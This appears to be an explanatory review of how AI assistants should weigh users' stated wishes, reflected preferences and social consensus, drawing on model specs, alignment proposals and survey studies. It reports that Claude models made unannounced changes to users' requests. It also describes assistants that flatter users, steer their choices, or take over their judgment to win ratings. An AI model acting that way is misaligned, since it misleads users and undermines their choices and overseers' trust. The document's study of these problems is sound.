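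The model that learns from ratings typically gives each answer a score. In a standard formula, the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the two scores. Suppose 100 raters see two replies to someone who can't choose between medicine and music. Seventy prefer the reply that picks one, and thirty prefer the reply that asks questions. The reply that picks one then scores about 0.85 higher, because ln(70/30) ≈ 0.85. An assistant trained to raise its score will tend to pick for everyone, including people like the thirty, unless something in the conversation shows which kind of reply the person prefers. The scores also don't measure how much each rater cared.

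Raters also judge advice before anyone has followed it. They can tell whether a breakup message reads well, but not whether the sender will regret it the next day. Claude users gave above-average ratings to conversations in which Claude risked taking over their judgment. Ratings may differ if developers ask raters which answer helps people think for themselves, as Cheng and colleagues did, instead of which answer they prefer.

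### OpenAI's Model Spec

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave, around faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes faithfulness to intent as the foundation and instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what people value. Because no instruction covers every situation, OpenAI also wants models to "go beyond just interpreting the specific instructions they receive".

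In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the most direct passage on long-term interests. OpenAI writes that a model fails people in cases they didn't foresee if it follows instructions only literally or aims for immediate approval, but that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" risks paternalism. OpenAI therefore wants its models to consider how a user might respond to new information or more time to think. The model can point out that the user may regret sending an angry email, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what they will decide as a decision they have already made.

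The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026), in *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定*, describes an example from the new version of OpenAI's Model Spec. A user who once asked the model not to let them order sweets on impulse now asks it to order a lava cake. OpenAI considers it a mistake either to simply place the order or to flatly refuse. The model should ask whether the user means to make an exception or would like to wait a little before deciding.

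Taking the user at their word can't settle this case, because they have said two different things. OpenAI's answer is to give a reminder, then leave the final decision to the person who wants cake now. That suits someone who wanted help to pause. It would disappoint someone like Alice, a user imagined by Carroll and colleagues, who asked her assistant to refuse such requests, because she could override that instruction just by saying so.

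Under the new version, 日本時事新聞 reports, a model should also distinguish what users have said from what it has inferred about them. If a request conflicts with a skill the user wants to learn, the model should briefly explain the trade-off, without an unwanted lecture, and let the user choose between having the work done and doing it together. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that users can ask for a one-sided answer, but the model shouldn't give one just because it infers they would like it.

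But OpenAI ranks users' requests third, after its own rules and then instructions from developers who build apps on its models. If Ana used an app from a company that sells courses for medical school entrance exams, the company could tell the model to discuss only medicine, and her question about music schools would rank below that instruction. In the *Model Spec* (2025), an earlier version with the same ranking, OpenAI trusts competition to discourage developers from restricting users too much, but competition may not help a user who doesn't know the restriction exists.

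Mowshowitz thinks many of the new examples have answers that are too obvious to teach a model what to do in hard cases. The angry email may be one of these, since most people would welcome a warning before sending it. It is harder to know whether Ana would welcome a question about her motives when she has asked only for help with a form. The document describes what OpenAI is aiming for, and as Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" it.

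### Following a borrowed want

If Ana got her want from her parents, an assistant that takes her at her word may be serving her parents. Following her behavior wouldn't solve this, because her family, and later the app, also influenced what she clicks on. The assistant also knows less about her past than her brother does. If it disregarded every want that came from other people, it would ignore most of what anyone asks for.

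One can also reply that people are free to follow a borrowed want if they choose. Ana may know that she got her interest from her mother and be glad she did. Ashton and Franklin mention an introverted professor who acts like an extravert in lectures because he cares about teaching well. Insisting that he behave the way that comes naturally to him wouldn't help him.

The reply is convincing only if the person has a real choice. If Ana's father reads her chats, she may ask for help with medicine without wanting it. She would then be pretending to want it, which social scientists call preference falsification, rather than having adopted someone else's want as her own. The assistant would be helping her pretend, though she may still need that help if she would lose his support by telling the truth.

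The reply also doesn't justify deferring to a want that the system itself supplied. If Ana accepts the line about helping people that the assistant suggested, and the assistant later treats it as her main reason for choosing medicine, the assistant is partly following its own suggestion. It could make this less likely by keeping track of which words came from Ana, and it wouldn't need to judge whether her parents had too much influence.

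### Ana's application and her feed

Taking Ana at her word works well for her application. She can still turn down a place, so helping her apply does little harm even if she is wrong about what she wants. Her evenings of jazz questions show that she enjoys jazz, but not that she would rather make a living from it. If the assistant made her statement vaguer to keep a musical career open, it would alter her request in the way AlShikh measured. It could instead mention the upcoming audition deadlines, in case she wants to apply for both, and drop the subject if she doesn't.

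The recommender has a lot of data on what Ana does but little on what she says she wants. Ashton and Franklin suggest that recommenders show users the preferences they have inferred and let users disagree. Someone who has watched several 1970s musicals could say that this isn't really their taste, and the recommender would treat those choices as exceptions. Similarly, the app could ask Ana one afternoon how many medical students' diaries she wants to see, and follow her answer when she is still scrolling at one in the morning.

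But if Ana asks the assistant whether she should study medicine or music, she hasn't stated a preference for it to follow. Her clicks don't help much either, because watching a free video doesn't show what she would give up for ten years of training.

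## Deferring to what users would want on reflection

If Ana can't say whether she prefers medicine or music, an assistant could try to work out which she would choose after thinking it over with good information. Several proposals for AI rely on this kind of reflected preference. They range from a plan for an AI powerful enough to reshape the world to a few sentences about how a chatbot should handle requests.

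### What humanity would wish for

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, asks what a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, should try to achieve. He starts with a man, Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside. It is in box B. Fred has decided on box A, but Yudkowsky says Fred's *volition* is for box B, because Fred would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

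Yudkowsky then applies this idea to everyone. The AI would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish to be and "had grown up farther together". It would act where these predicted wishes agree. A strong, clear wish held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%, so agreement isn't decided by majority vote. The AI would also need more agreement to make something happen than to prevent it.

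The word "together" matters because people develop by dealing with one another. Yudkowsky hopes the AI's prediction will include the social forces that make people kinder, and he doesn't want it to predict who they would become if they made their decisions alone "in a padded cell". So he isn't trying to remove other people's influence from what someone wants. The AI would predict what Ana would want if she and her parents all grew wiser and she had spent years talking to them.

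Some influences would presumably make people worse. Yudkowsky suggests that people's extrapolated wishes could be used to exclude these, but those wishes depend on which influences the AI has already included. He accepts that the programmers' starting point may affect the result.

He also considers predicting each person's wishes separately and giving everyone their own. He rejects this as a starting point because the programmers would have to permanently settle who counts as a person and how people's wishes interact. Humanity could still choose such an arrangement later.

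Nobody knows how to make these predictions, and they would be hard to check. Yudkowsky discusses appointing a "Last Judge" to approve or reject the predicted outcome. But even a good future would probably shock people today, just as the America of 2000 would have shocked many Americans in 1800.

Yudkowsky's advice for everyday life is much more cautious. A helpful person shouldn't extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond the point where the friend would readily agree, because people are bad at such predictions and too eager to run one another's lives. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept his answer. He thinks a superintelligence would need different precautions, partly because it might have a complete readout of Fred's brain. An assistant that has only Ana's messages is in much the same position as a friend.

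### Limits on how AI may change people

Kanwal and Tran don't try to predict what people would finally want. Their proposal, Constructive Alignment, would regulate how AI systems change people's preferences along the way. They distinguish four layers of preference. For Ana, these might be:

- a short-term want, to watch one more video tonight
- a practical goal, to pass chemistry
- a commitment that is part of her identity, to be someone who finishes what she starts
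- a value, caring about people who suffer

In their model, x is the state of the world, θ the person's preferences in all four layers, and b her beliefs. The AI takes an action a within an interaction design m, which covers things like the wording of a question or the order of the options. Together, these determine the probabilities of what comes next:

(xₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁, bₜ₊₁) ~ P(· | xₜ, θₜ, bₜ, aₜ, mₜ)

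Unlike Carroll and colleagues' model of changing rewards, this model separates beliefs from preferences, and the AI's actions from its designers' decisions. The AI tries to improve the person's well-being over the whole period, though it can only estimate that well-being. Five conditions limit how it may do so.

| Condition | What it requires | Example for Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Limited conflict between her layers of preference | The app doesn't keep her watching when she means to study |
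| Reflective endorsement | Little regret when she looks back at the end | She still approves of how the assistant helped her choose |
| Bounded influence | Preferences that stay fairly close to a baseline | The assistant sways her little more than a school careers adviser would |
| Epistemic integrity | Factual beliefs that don't become less accurate | The assistant doesn't exaggerate what doctors earn |
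| Empowerment under uncertainty | More open options when the AI is unsure what she wants | The assistant reminds her of audition deadlines |

The condition on influence counts a lasting change again in every period, because Kanwal and Tran measure the gap between a person's expected preferences with the AI and under the baseline, then add up the gaps over time. If one good conversation permanently raised Ana's interest in music by 0.1 on some scale, it would use up an influence budget of 2 in twenty weeks, even if her interest never changed again.

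Kanwal and Tran leave open how to measure the layers, where to set the limits and which baseline to use. They also concede that staying close to a no-intervention baseline would be wrong for someone whose preferences come from addiction or discrimination. Someone has to decide which changes count as improvements, because the equations don't define this.

### Interviewing people about their values

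Another approach is to ask people what matters to them. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) defines values as things people pay attention to in a choice because they care about them for their own sake. Someone picking a restaurant for dinner with an old friend may check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for a real conversation, but only the check for quiet reflects a value.

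The researchers recruited 500 people who were representative of Americans in age, sex and political affiliation. Each person chose one of three questions that a user might ask a chatbot. In one, a Christian girl who is considering an abortion asks what she should do. The researchers then used the language model GPT-4 to interview participants about what the chatbot should consider and what they had paid attention to when making similar choices. Anyone who offered a slogan, such as "Abortion is murder", got a follow-up question about what lay behind it. GPT-4 summarized each person's answers on a "values card", which the person could edit. Almost all participants (97%) ended up with a card.

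Participants then read stories, also written by GPT-4, about people who moved from one value to another, and said whether each person had become wiser. When a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one. The result, which they call a *moral graph*, had 85 values and 100 arrows. They ranked the values with PageRank, a method developed for ranking web pages. If one participant considers value B wiser than A, and another considers C wiser than B, C gets some credit from both votes.

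This ranking seemed to favor relevant experience. "Informed Autonomy" was the most common value in the 60 interviews in which participants mentioned having had or considered an abortion. As more votes came in, it rose towards the top of the PageRank ranking but fell slightly in the ranking by direct votes. Afterwards, 89.1% of participants felt well represented, and 89% thought their own value was ranked fairly.

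Participants also said they had a clearer idea afterward of what was important to them. The interview may have uncovered their values or helped to form them, and their approval doesn't show which. The face experiment suggests they might also accept a well-written card that was slightly wrong.

The arrows are harder to trust. The researchers told GPT-4 to write each story so that the change looked like a gain in wisdom, so participants may have agreed because the story was convincing. A fairer test would show other participants a story in which someone's values changed in the opposite direction. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4's biases could affect the results. They had not yet tested whether people would like an assistant trained on the graph.

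They still prefer this method to Yudkowsky's because people can inspect the result. If Ana's card said she cares about being admired and she thought this was inaccurate, she could change it, but she couldn't easily correct a prediction made from a scan of her brain.

### What Anthropic asks of Claude

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, requires much less prediction. Askell and colleagues want Claude to consider users' immediate desires, the final goals behind them, standards they haven't mentioned, their autonomy and their well-being. Someone who asks Claude to fix one bug probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs but not necessarily fix them. The user already has this goal, so Claude doesn't have to imagine how reflection would change them.

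Askell and colleagues mention reflection when they discuss users' reliance on Claude. Someone who asks for code may be happy never to learn how to write it, and Claude can then provide the code. But if the person has said that they want to improve, Claude should take that into account. If Ana has told Claude that she wants to become a better writer, for example, it should probably help her revise her personal statement instead of writing it for her.

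If a request is truly ambiguous, Claude should ask. It can voice concerns, but users have the right to decide about things "within their own life and purview". Claude is also supposed to be open about any way it isn't fully helping. But the unannounced changes AlShikh found show that writing this principle down has not been enough to make Claude models follow it.

### When reflection is finished

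An assistant that helps Ana think needs some way to tell when she has thought enough. *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2025) argues that algorithms should act as "thought partners" that bring people closer to *reflective equilibrium*, a term from the philosopher John Rawls. The paper uses it to mean what a person would choose after carefully considering all the information available at the time.

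They define a person's error as the difference between her actual choice and this ideal one. Economists who rely on revealed preferences assume that the error is near zero. Those who favor *nudges*, small changes in how options are presented, usually assume that everyone errs in the same direction, for example by saving too little. A thought partner would make neither assumption. In an early savings program that Ludwig and colleagues admire, workers talked to a financial consultant about what they could afford. 28% then raised their savings immediately, 56% chose to wait until their next pay raise, and 16% chose not to save more.

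Ludwig and colleagues suggest testing whether people have reached reflective equilibrium by showing them new arguments and other ways of framing the decision. If they don't change their minds, they may have reached it. The researchers call this test imperfect, and Ana's case shows why. She might stick to medicine because she has thought it through, or because after seventeen years of hearing about it she can't take anything else seriously.

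The economist Abhishek Nagaraj supports Ludwig and colleagues' aim but thinks a choice can pass such a test and still fail later. In *A comment on "Algorithms as a Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium"* (2025), he imagines a seventy-year-old who realizes from experience that a choice he once endorsed on reflection was wrong for him. Ludwig and colleagues exclude this problem by definition, since they don't count a decision as a mistake just because the person's preferences change afterwards. Their definition gives an assistant a clearer target, but it favors Ana at eighteen over Ana at forty, and they don't explain why.

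Nagaraj also doubts that an assistant can prompt reflection without influencing where it leads. The assistant may flatter users, or sound so authoritative that they stop thinking, and its design affects which considerations they notice. He suggests safeguards, such as showing users opposing arguments and how uncertain the assistant is. He adds that people tend to value an outcome more, and regret it less, when they feel the decision was theirs. Ana might therefore be less committed to the right career if the assistant had found it for her.

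To test this idea, Nagaraj had two AI agents choose between a practical car and a luxury one. He designed one agent to be tempted by the luxury car even though the practical one suited its values better. General advice about practicality didn't overcome the temptation, but a reminder to reflect on its own values did. This is weak evidence about people, because Nagaraj had decided in advance which choice was right. The agents also got the reminder only if they picked the luxury car. An assistant that asked Ana to think again only when she chose music would be steering her, even if its wording were neutral.

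### Better off, as judged by themselves

Economists and lawyers have argued about a similar problem for years. In their 2008 book *Nudge*, Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein said that nudges should "make choosers better off, as judged by themselves". The economist Robert Sugden objects that they switch between two interpretations of this phrase, and that the book would have been less persuasive if they had kept to either one. He defends this charge in a reply to Sunstein (Sugden 2017). According to *Sugden v. Sunstein on Nudging, Round 2* (2019), Sugden thinks one interpretation covers only fairly rare problems of self-control, while the other lets nudgers put their own preferences ahead of those of the people they nudge.

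Sunstein (2017), in *'Better Off, as Judged by Themselves'*, distinguishes three kinds of cases in which people are nudged. In the first, people already know what they want and need help getting it, as Ana might need a list of deadlines. In the second, they have a self-control problem, as Ana might when she is still scrolling at one in the morning. In the third, they would be content with more than one outcome, or the nudge shapes what they prefer.

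*Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences* (Collins, 2018) quotes Sunstein's example of Mary, whose employer automatically enrolls her in a cheap health plan with limited coverage. She likes it and doesn't want to switch. In a parallel world, she starts with an expensive, comprehensive plan and likes that one just as much. For such cases, Sunstein suggests measuring people's welfare directly, or finding out what informed people usually pick when they have to choose for themselves.

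Sugden replies that if Mary's preference depends on which plan she starts with, nobody can use that preference to choose her starting plan. *Sugden v. Sunstein on Nudging, Round 3* (2019) explains that the standard would need a way to choose between the judgments she makes in different contexts. Measuring her welfare directly doesn't solve this, because somebody else then has to decide what counts as welfare. The choices of other informed people are evidence about Mary only to the extent that she resembles them.

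Sugden had made a more general criticism in 2016 with Gerardo Infante and Guilhem Lecouteux. They argued that economists often write as if each person contained a rational agent with consistent preferences, trapped inside a faulty psychology, so that removing the errors from people's choices would reveal those preferences. Sugden and his coauthors objected that economists have no independent way to tell which choices are errors, and no good reason to think the inner agent exists.

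Suppose Ana favors medicine when the assistant mentions patients first, and music when it mentions her evenings first. She has the same facts both times and isn't confused about them. Nothing identifies either answer as a mistake, so correcting her mistakes wouldn't reveal which career she "really" prefers. *Banishing the Inner Econ and Justifying Paternalistic Nudges* similarly argues that people have no stable ranking to recover because they construct their preferences when they choose. The essay still defends some nudges, but uses a different standard for what counts as choosing badly.

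This criticism doesn't rule out every appeal to reflection. Fred wants the diamond before and after he learns which box it is in, so we can explain why he would switch boxes without an inner agent. If Ana wanted medicine only because she thought the training took five years, telling her that it takes ten would help her in the same way. The criticism applies once she knows the facts and still has to decide how much her evenings at the piano matter. An assistant that claimed to have discovered her reflected preference then would be making the decision for her.

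### Two assistants answer Ana

Suppose Ana asks two assistants whether she should study medicine or music. Both have read months of her conversations.

The first assistant infers what Ana would want on reflection. It notices that she asks about jazz harmony every evening and keeps putting off chemistry, so it tells her that music is what she really loves and offers to draft an application to a conservatory. It could be right, and an outsider can notice habits that Ana has overlooked. But she may play jazz to relax, and avoid chemistry because she is afraid of failing. Her agreement would be weak evidence that the assistant guessed correctly, since she may just be accepting a plausible explanation from a confident source.

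The second assistant asks what absorbed her during the week at the clinic, when she last practiced the piano, and how she imagines a dull workday in each career. It gives her the facts about training, pay and admissions for both, suggests spending a day with a working musician and a day on a ward, and leaves the choice to her.

These questions influence her too. If the assistant asks whether she would still want medicine if her parents didn't care, it implies that their hopes shouldn't count, though she may consider them a good reason. If it asks her to justify each preference, she may favor whichever career is easier to defend, as the people who explained their taste in posters seem to have done. The assistant can reduce these effects by asking the same questions about both careers and suggesting that she notice her reactions before she explains them. Ana can also object to a question she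 finds unfair, which she can't do with an inference the assistant doesn't share.

The second assistant takes longer, and some users would find it irritating. In Cheng and colleagues' test, people slightly preferred ordinary answers to ones that left more of the judgment to them. If Ana asks for its opinion, the assistant can give one, as long as it says what the opinion is based on and what it doesn't know. It would be better to wait until she has answered the questions herself, so that its guess doesn't become her starting point.

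If Ana then says she has thought about it and wants to study medicine, the assistant should follow Yudkowsky's advice to friends and help her with the form. If it still suspects that she would be happier as a musician, it can tell her so once, and she can come back to the question before the audition deadline.

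## Deferring to social consensus

If Ana learned from her family to want medicine, an assistant looking for a desire that is hers alone may never find one. It could instead follow standards that people have agreed on. People can read, argue about and change these standards.

Researchers who want AI to follow a consensus mostly mean agreement on how AI should behave. For example, people could agree on how an assistant should treat someone choosing between medicine and music, rather than on whether medicine is the better career.

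### Standards for an assistant's role

Tan Zhi-Xuan and three colleagues make the fullest case for this in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They point out that most training methods treat preferences as if each person had formed them alone. Engineers could correct this by letting one person's satisfaction depend on another's, so that Ana's score for a career would include some of her mother's happiness. But the score wouldn't show whether her mother's hopes ought to count, or whether her mother had bullied her into caring about them. Engineers would need a standard from outside Ana's preferences to decide either question.

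Zhi-Xuan and colleagues look for this standard in the role an AI system plays. They suggest that a good assistant doesn't assume it knows what a user prefers. It helps with hard choices without pretending that one option is clearly better, leaves room for the user's values to change, and refuses to harm other people. They think developers already train assistants this way but don't describe it in these terms. A rater who judges which of two answers is more helpful is applying a standard for assistants, and may not want either answer herself.

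People disagree about what makes a good assistant, and one response is to add up their preferences. The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that, under certain assumptions, a planner who respects unanimous preferences must maximize a weighted sum of everyone's utility:

U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

Weighting people's preferences requires comparing how strong they are, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that nobody has a neutral way to do this. The answers that developers collect may also measure the wrong thing. If most users say they would enjoy a chatbot that writes out copyrighted stories, that doesn't settle whether it should, because doing so harms the stories' writers. One could give those writers a veto. Similarly, if most raters don't notice a certain kind of insult, adding up their ratings will produce an assistant that insults the people who do.

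They therefore propose that the people a system affects should negotiate its standards, with different standards for different kinds of system. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, gives the example of a hospital where nurses may focus on caring for the whole patient and physicians on accurate diagnosis. Averaging their preferences could hide this difference. Li also warns that groups differ in how well they can organize and express their values, so asking everyone to take part could worsen existing inequalities.

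Negotiations can fail, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that an AI could then follow norms people would have agreed on. This requires predicting a hypothetical agreement, which is about as hard as predicting what Ana would want on reflection. They also answer, more convincingly, that when a system hardly affects anyone else, people don't need to agree and can each use an assistant that serves their own goals. Ana's choice between medicine and music mostly affects only her, but her personal statement affects other people too, so the assistant should follow any rules the medical schools have set about help from AI.

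### A constitution from a thousand Americans

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) tested whether the public could write an assistant's principles. The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults who had some familiarity with generative AI. Participants voted on short statements about how a chatbot should behave and could add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. After the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and irrelevant suggestions, 275 statements remained.

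The researchers sorted participants into two groups by how they had voted, estimated the share of each group that agreed with each statement, and multiplied the two shares to get its score. Suppose 65% of participants belong to one group and 35% to the other. If 95% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller one agree with a statement, it has the support of about 76% of all participants but scores only 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38. A statement that 86% of each group supports scores 0.74. The cutoff was about 0.72, so only the second statement would have been included.

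Huang and colleagues chose that cutoff only to match the constitution Anthropic was using for Claude at the time, which contained 95 separate ideas. They took the highest-scoring statements until they had the same number. The two documents overlapped by about half. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities.

The researchers trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The models did equally well on language and mathematics, and the one trained on the public's principles showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a test for stereotypes. But the researchers couldn't directly measure how closely either model followed its principles, and they didn't ask the public what to do when two principles conflict.

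*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process is a kind of majority rule. Multiplying the shares protects a minority only if its members vote alike on enough statements to form a group. A statement that 5% of each group strongly oppose and everyone else supports still scores about 0.90.

*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* describes the Habermas Machine, a system that writes a joint statement for a small group instead of counting votes on separate statements. Participants first write down their opinions on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafts many possible group statements, and a second model predicts how each participant would rank them. The system combines the predicted rankings as in a ranked-choice election. Participants see the results, vote on them and write criticisms, which the system uses to produce new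 drafts.

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested the system with 5,734 people. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, according to *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics* (Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health). Groups were less divided after using the system, but not after talking without a mediator.

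The Habermas Machine creates some of the agreement it reports. People may want that from a mediator, but it makes the final statement a poor measure of what the group thought beforehand. Its predictions of participants' votes may also be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English, who would then have less say without knowing it.

### Hearing one opinion a hundred times

Suppose a hundred people who know Ana all say that medicine is a good life. Their agreement is much weaker evidence if most of them got the idea from one another than if each had reached it independently. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) showed that a set of dependent sources is worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones.

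To work out how many, suppose that n people estimate how good a doctor's life is, and that each estimate has an error with variance σ² (its average squared size, if the errors average out to zero). If the errors are independent, the average of all the estimates has a variance of σ²/n. If every pair of errors has a correlation of r, the variance is σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. Setting this equal to σ²/m, the variance for m independent people, gives the effective number:

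m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For 100 people with a correlation of 0.1, this is 100/10.9, or about nine.

| Correlation between errors | 100 people count as | 10,000 people count as |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 99 |
| 0.1 | 9.2 | 10.0 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

As the crowd grows, the effective number of independent people approaches 1/r. If the correlation r is 0.1, a whole country counts as at most ten.

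Researchers have measured such correlations among AI systems that grade other systems' work. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.391 between the errors of nine AI judges, which makes them only as informative as 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports that 21 AI judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones. The error correlation was 0.53 for judges built on the same family of models and 0.34 for judges from different families. Ana would likewise probably learn more from a musician or a former doctor than from another doctor in her family.

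Nobody has measured this correlation for opinions about careers, so the figure of nine is only an illustration. The formula is also about shared errors, not shared opinions. If a hundred people each burned a hand on the same stove, their agreement that it is hot is excellent evidence.

People who copy one another's desires also copy one another's mistakes. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (Davis-Stober, 2014) notes that people's predictions become more alike when they can see each other's, which can make the crowd less accurate. Music Lab's download counts may have made its charts less accurate in a similar way, and an assistant that gives millions of people the same advice might have a similar effect. If Girard were right that nearly all desires are copied, Ana could learn very little from medicine's popularity about whether it is worth wanting.

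The formula matters when someone uses a consensus as evidence of what is good, but it doesn't apply when people use one to settle how they will live together. If a hundred residents of a building agree to keep quiet after eleven, the rule has a hundred supporters even if most of them took the idea from one neighbor. Each resident counts because the rule affects them, whether or not they formed their view independently.

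An assistant that tells Ana most people admire doctors is offering evidence, which it should give less weight to the extent that people copied their opinions from each other. When it follows a public rule against making up volunteer work, it is keeping to an agreement, so it has no reason to ask where the rule's supporters got their views. An agreement can still be flawed in other ways, for example if people accepted it out of fear or were wrong about what everyone else wanted.

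### What people think others want

In *pluralistic ignorance*, most people privately hold one opinion but think most others hold the opposite one. The economist Timur Kuran's idea of preference falsification helps explain how this happens. When people misrepresent what they want, others believe them. In the late Soviet Union, for example, many people opposed the regime but believed that others supported it.

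Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, asked 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia, whether women should be free to work outside the home. The men answered anonymously in sessions of 30 people from the same area, and 87% said yes. The researchers also rewarded them for correctly guessing how many others in their session had said yes, and about three quarters guessed too low.

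The researchers then told a random half of the men the true figure for their session. Afterwards, each man could take a gift card or sign his wife up for a job-matching service. About 32% of the informed men chose the service, compared with 23% of the others. Three to five months later, about 16% of the informed men said their wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% of the others. The study was too small to show whether more wives had found work.

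The men might have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. To check this, Bursztyn and colleagues ran a national survey of about 1,500 men and gave half of them a list of opinions. These men reported only how many they agreed with, so nobody could tell which ones. Some of the lists included the opinion about women working, and by comparing the average counts for lists with and without it, they estimated support at 80%. Among men asked directly, support was almost the same, at 82%, so few men seem to have hidden their views.

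Support also depends on what people are asked. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* describes a later survey of students at a university in Riyadh, which largely replicated the finding that people underestimate support for women working. The pattern was markedly different for questions about how women's work affects the family.

Only 4% of the men in the national survey had wives who worked outside the home. An AI system that learned the local norm from behavior would probably conclude that most men opposed women doing so. It would then discourage women from applying for jobs, which would make that mistaken belief harder to correct. A private survey would give the system a much more accurate picture of what men think. But if consensus is supposed to mean agreement among the people affected, these surveys left out women, who are affected most. When a Saudi company told women looking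 for work about the men's support, the share who chose a better-paid job outside the home over a similar one at home rose from 18% to about 33%.

Ana's family could have the same problem. Her parents may each praise medicine because they think the other really wants her to study it. If Ana asked each of them alone, she might find that neither minds what she studies.

Asking in private works only if people still know what they want. Someone who risks punishment for showing a desire may learn to suppress it even in her own mind, and come to sincerely defend the rule that forbids it. This is *preference inversion*. Unlike the fox, who gave up grapes he couldn't reach, she gives up something others would punish her for pursuing. An anonymous survey would record her support for the rule as genuine. But preference inversion is hard to test for and, like adaptive preferences, the idea can become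 an excuse to dismiss what people say.

### Norms in a world of personal assistants

Even a sincere consensus can become outdated. Researchers at Google DeepMind published a mathematical model in July 2026 of how values might change in a society where everyone has a personal assistant. In this model, Tomašev and colleagues represent a person's values as a point V in a space with many dimensions. At each step, the point moves:

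new V = V + s(N − V) + α(M − V) + k(E − V) + a small random change

Each term pulls the person towards something:

- N is the average of her friends' values, and s is the strength of their influence.
- M is the assistant's record of her values, and α is the strength of its influence.
- E is the set of values that works best in current conditions, and k is how fast she learns from experience.

The assistant updates its record as she changes:

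new M = M + λ(V − M)

If λ is small, the record mostly reflects what she used to value. Tomašev and colleagues call α "alignment strength" because they assume that the more closely an assistant follows its record of people's values, the more they trust it and so let it influence them.

These equations imply that if conditions change at a steady rate, a person ends up (α + λ)/(λk) steps behind them. The table uses this formula with k = 0.05, the model's default.

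| Assistant's influence (α) | How fast it updates its record (λ) | Steps the person is behind |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 120 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 40 |

An assistant with more influence (α) always leaves its user further behind, though a faster update rate (λ) partly offsets this. The user may not notice, because the gap between her values and the assistant's record depends on λ and the speed of change, but not on α. If she judges the assistant by how well its record seems to match her values, it will look just as good when both are badly out of date.

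Another derived result is that strong social ties keep groups in different conditions from reaching their own best values. Suppose the best value is +1 for one group and −1 for another. Without ties, each group reaches its best value. With ties, they settle at k/(k + 2s) and −k/(k + 2s), where k is the strength of learning and s is the strength of social influence. If the two strengths are equal, the groups settle at +0.33 and −0.33, and stronger ties move them closer to zero. Personal assistants don't add to this loss of diversity while conditions stay the same, because their records eventually catch up with their users.

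A shared constitution adds to the convergence between the two groups. In an extension of the model, every assistant is also drawn towards one fixed set of values chosen by its developer. If these values are at zero and pull on users as strongly as learning does, the groups settle at +0.5 and −0.5 even if they never meet. If social ties are equally strong, they settle at +0.25 and −0.25. The equations would be the same if the public had voted for the constitution.

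Other results come from simulations, most with 1,000 pairs of people and assistants. When conditions changed suddenly, people took longer to recover if their assistants had more influence, especially if the assistants were slow to update. In one simulation of 150 steps, people with influential assistants seemed stuck with their old values, though the equations imply that they would eventually have adapted if nothing else had changed. With the default settings, the remaining gap halves about every 30 steps when α is 0.1 and about every 90 when it is 0.5. So after a single shock, what Tomašev and colleagues call "value lock-in" is a long delay. It can last indefinitely only if conditions keep changing.

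In the simulations, social influence helped when people's values fluctuated a lot at random. Averaging their values with their friends' canceled out some of the noise and brought everyone closer to the best values.

The conclusions depend most on the assumption that E is the right set of values to move towards. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that if a society is becoming crueler, an assistant that holds people to their earlier values might protect them. They also assume that everyone has an assistant, that all assistants have the same settings and that values change according to simple linear rules. They chose the model's settings rather than estimating them from data on real people, so it can show which effects to look for but not how likely they are.

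They suggest that an assistant could weaken its influence when a user's values no longer suit her conditions. The assistant would have to know which values do suit her conditions, and people often disagree about that. An assistant that quickly updated its record of her values would need to know less. If Ana came home from a concert wanting to be a musician, it would take her seriously that evening instead of reminding her how often she had mentioned medicine.

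Developers could update a public constitution by repeating the vote every few years. But many voters would have spent the years between votes talking to assistants trained on the previous version, which might influence how they vote. Developers could look for this influence by comparing their votes with those of people who rarely use assistants, though the two groups might also differ in other ways.
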